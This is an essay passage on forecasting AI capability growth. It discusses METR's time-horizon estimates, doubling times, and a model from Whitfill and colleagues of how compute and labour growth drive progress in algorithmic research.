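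The starting trend may already be out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the time horizon, estimated that one-month tasks were about eight doublings beyond OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. AI would reach that level in autumn 2029 if the doubling time is 218 days, or in summer 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins, if it is four months. The faster growth since 2024 is also a problem for the formula, because no known jump in compute growth explains it. If new methods can speed up progress without faster growth in compute, they might also partly offset a slowdown.

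The most important assumption is that compute, rather than labour, limits research on algorithms. This rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix how adding labour changes the result. If labour counts for a third of research effort and the return to research is 1, then:

horizon growth ∝ (5 ÷ 3) × compute growth + (1 ÷ 3) × labour growth

Suppose compute and labour start out growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour growth stays the same, the time horizon grows at 58% of its old rate, only slightly better than 50%, because hiring more people can't make up for much of the lost compute. But if AI agents also tripled the growth rate of labour, the time horizon would grow at 92% of its old rate, and the slowdown in compute might be hardly noticeable. In its paper, METR expected both that limits on compute would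 slow progress somewhat and that AI would begin to automate much of the research once its time horizon reached tens of hours.
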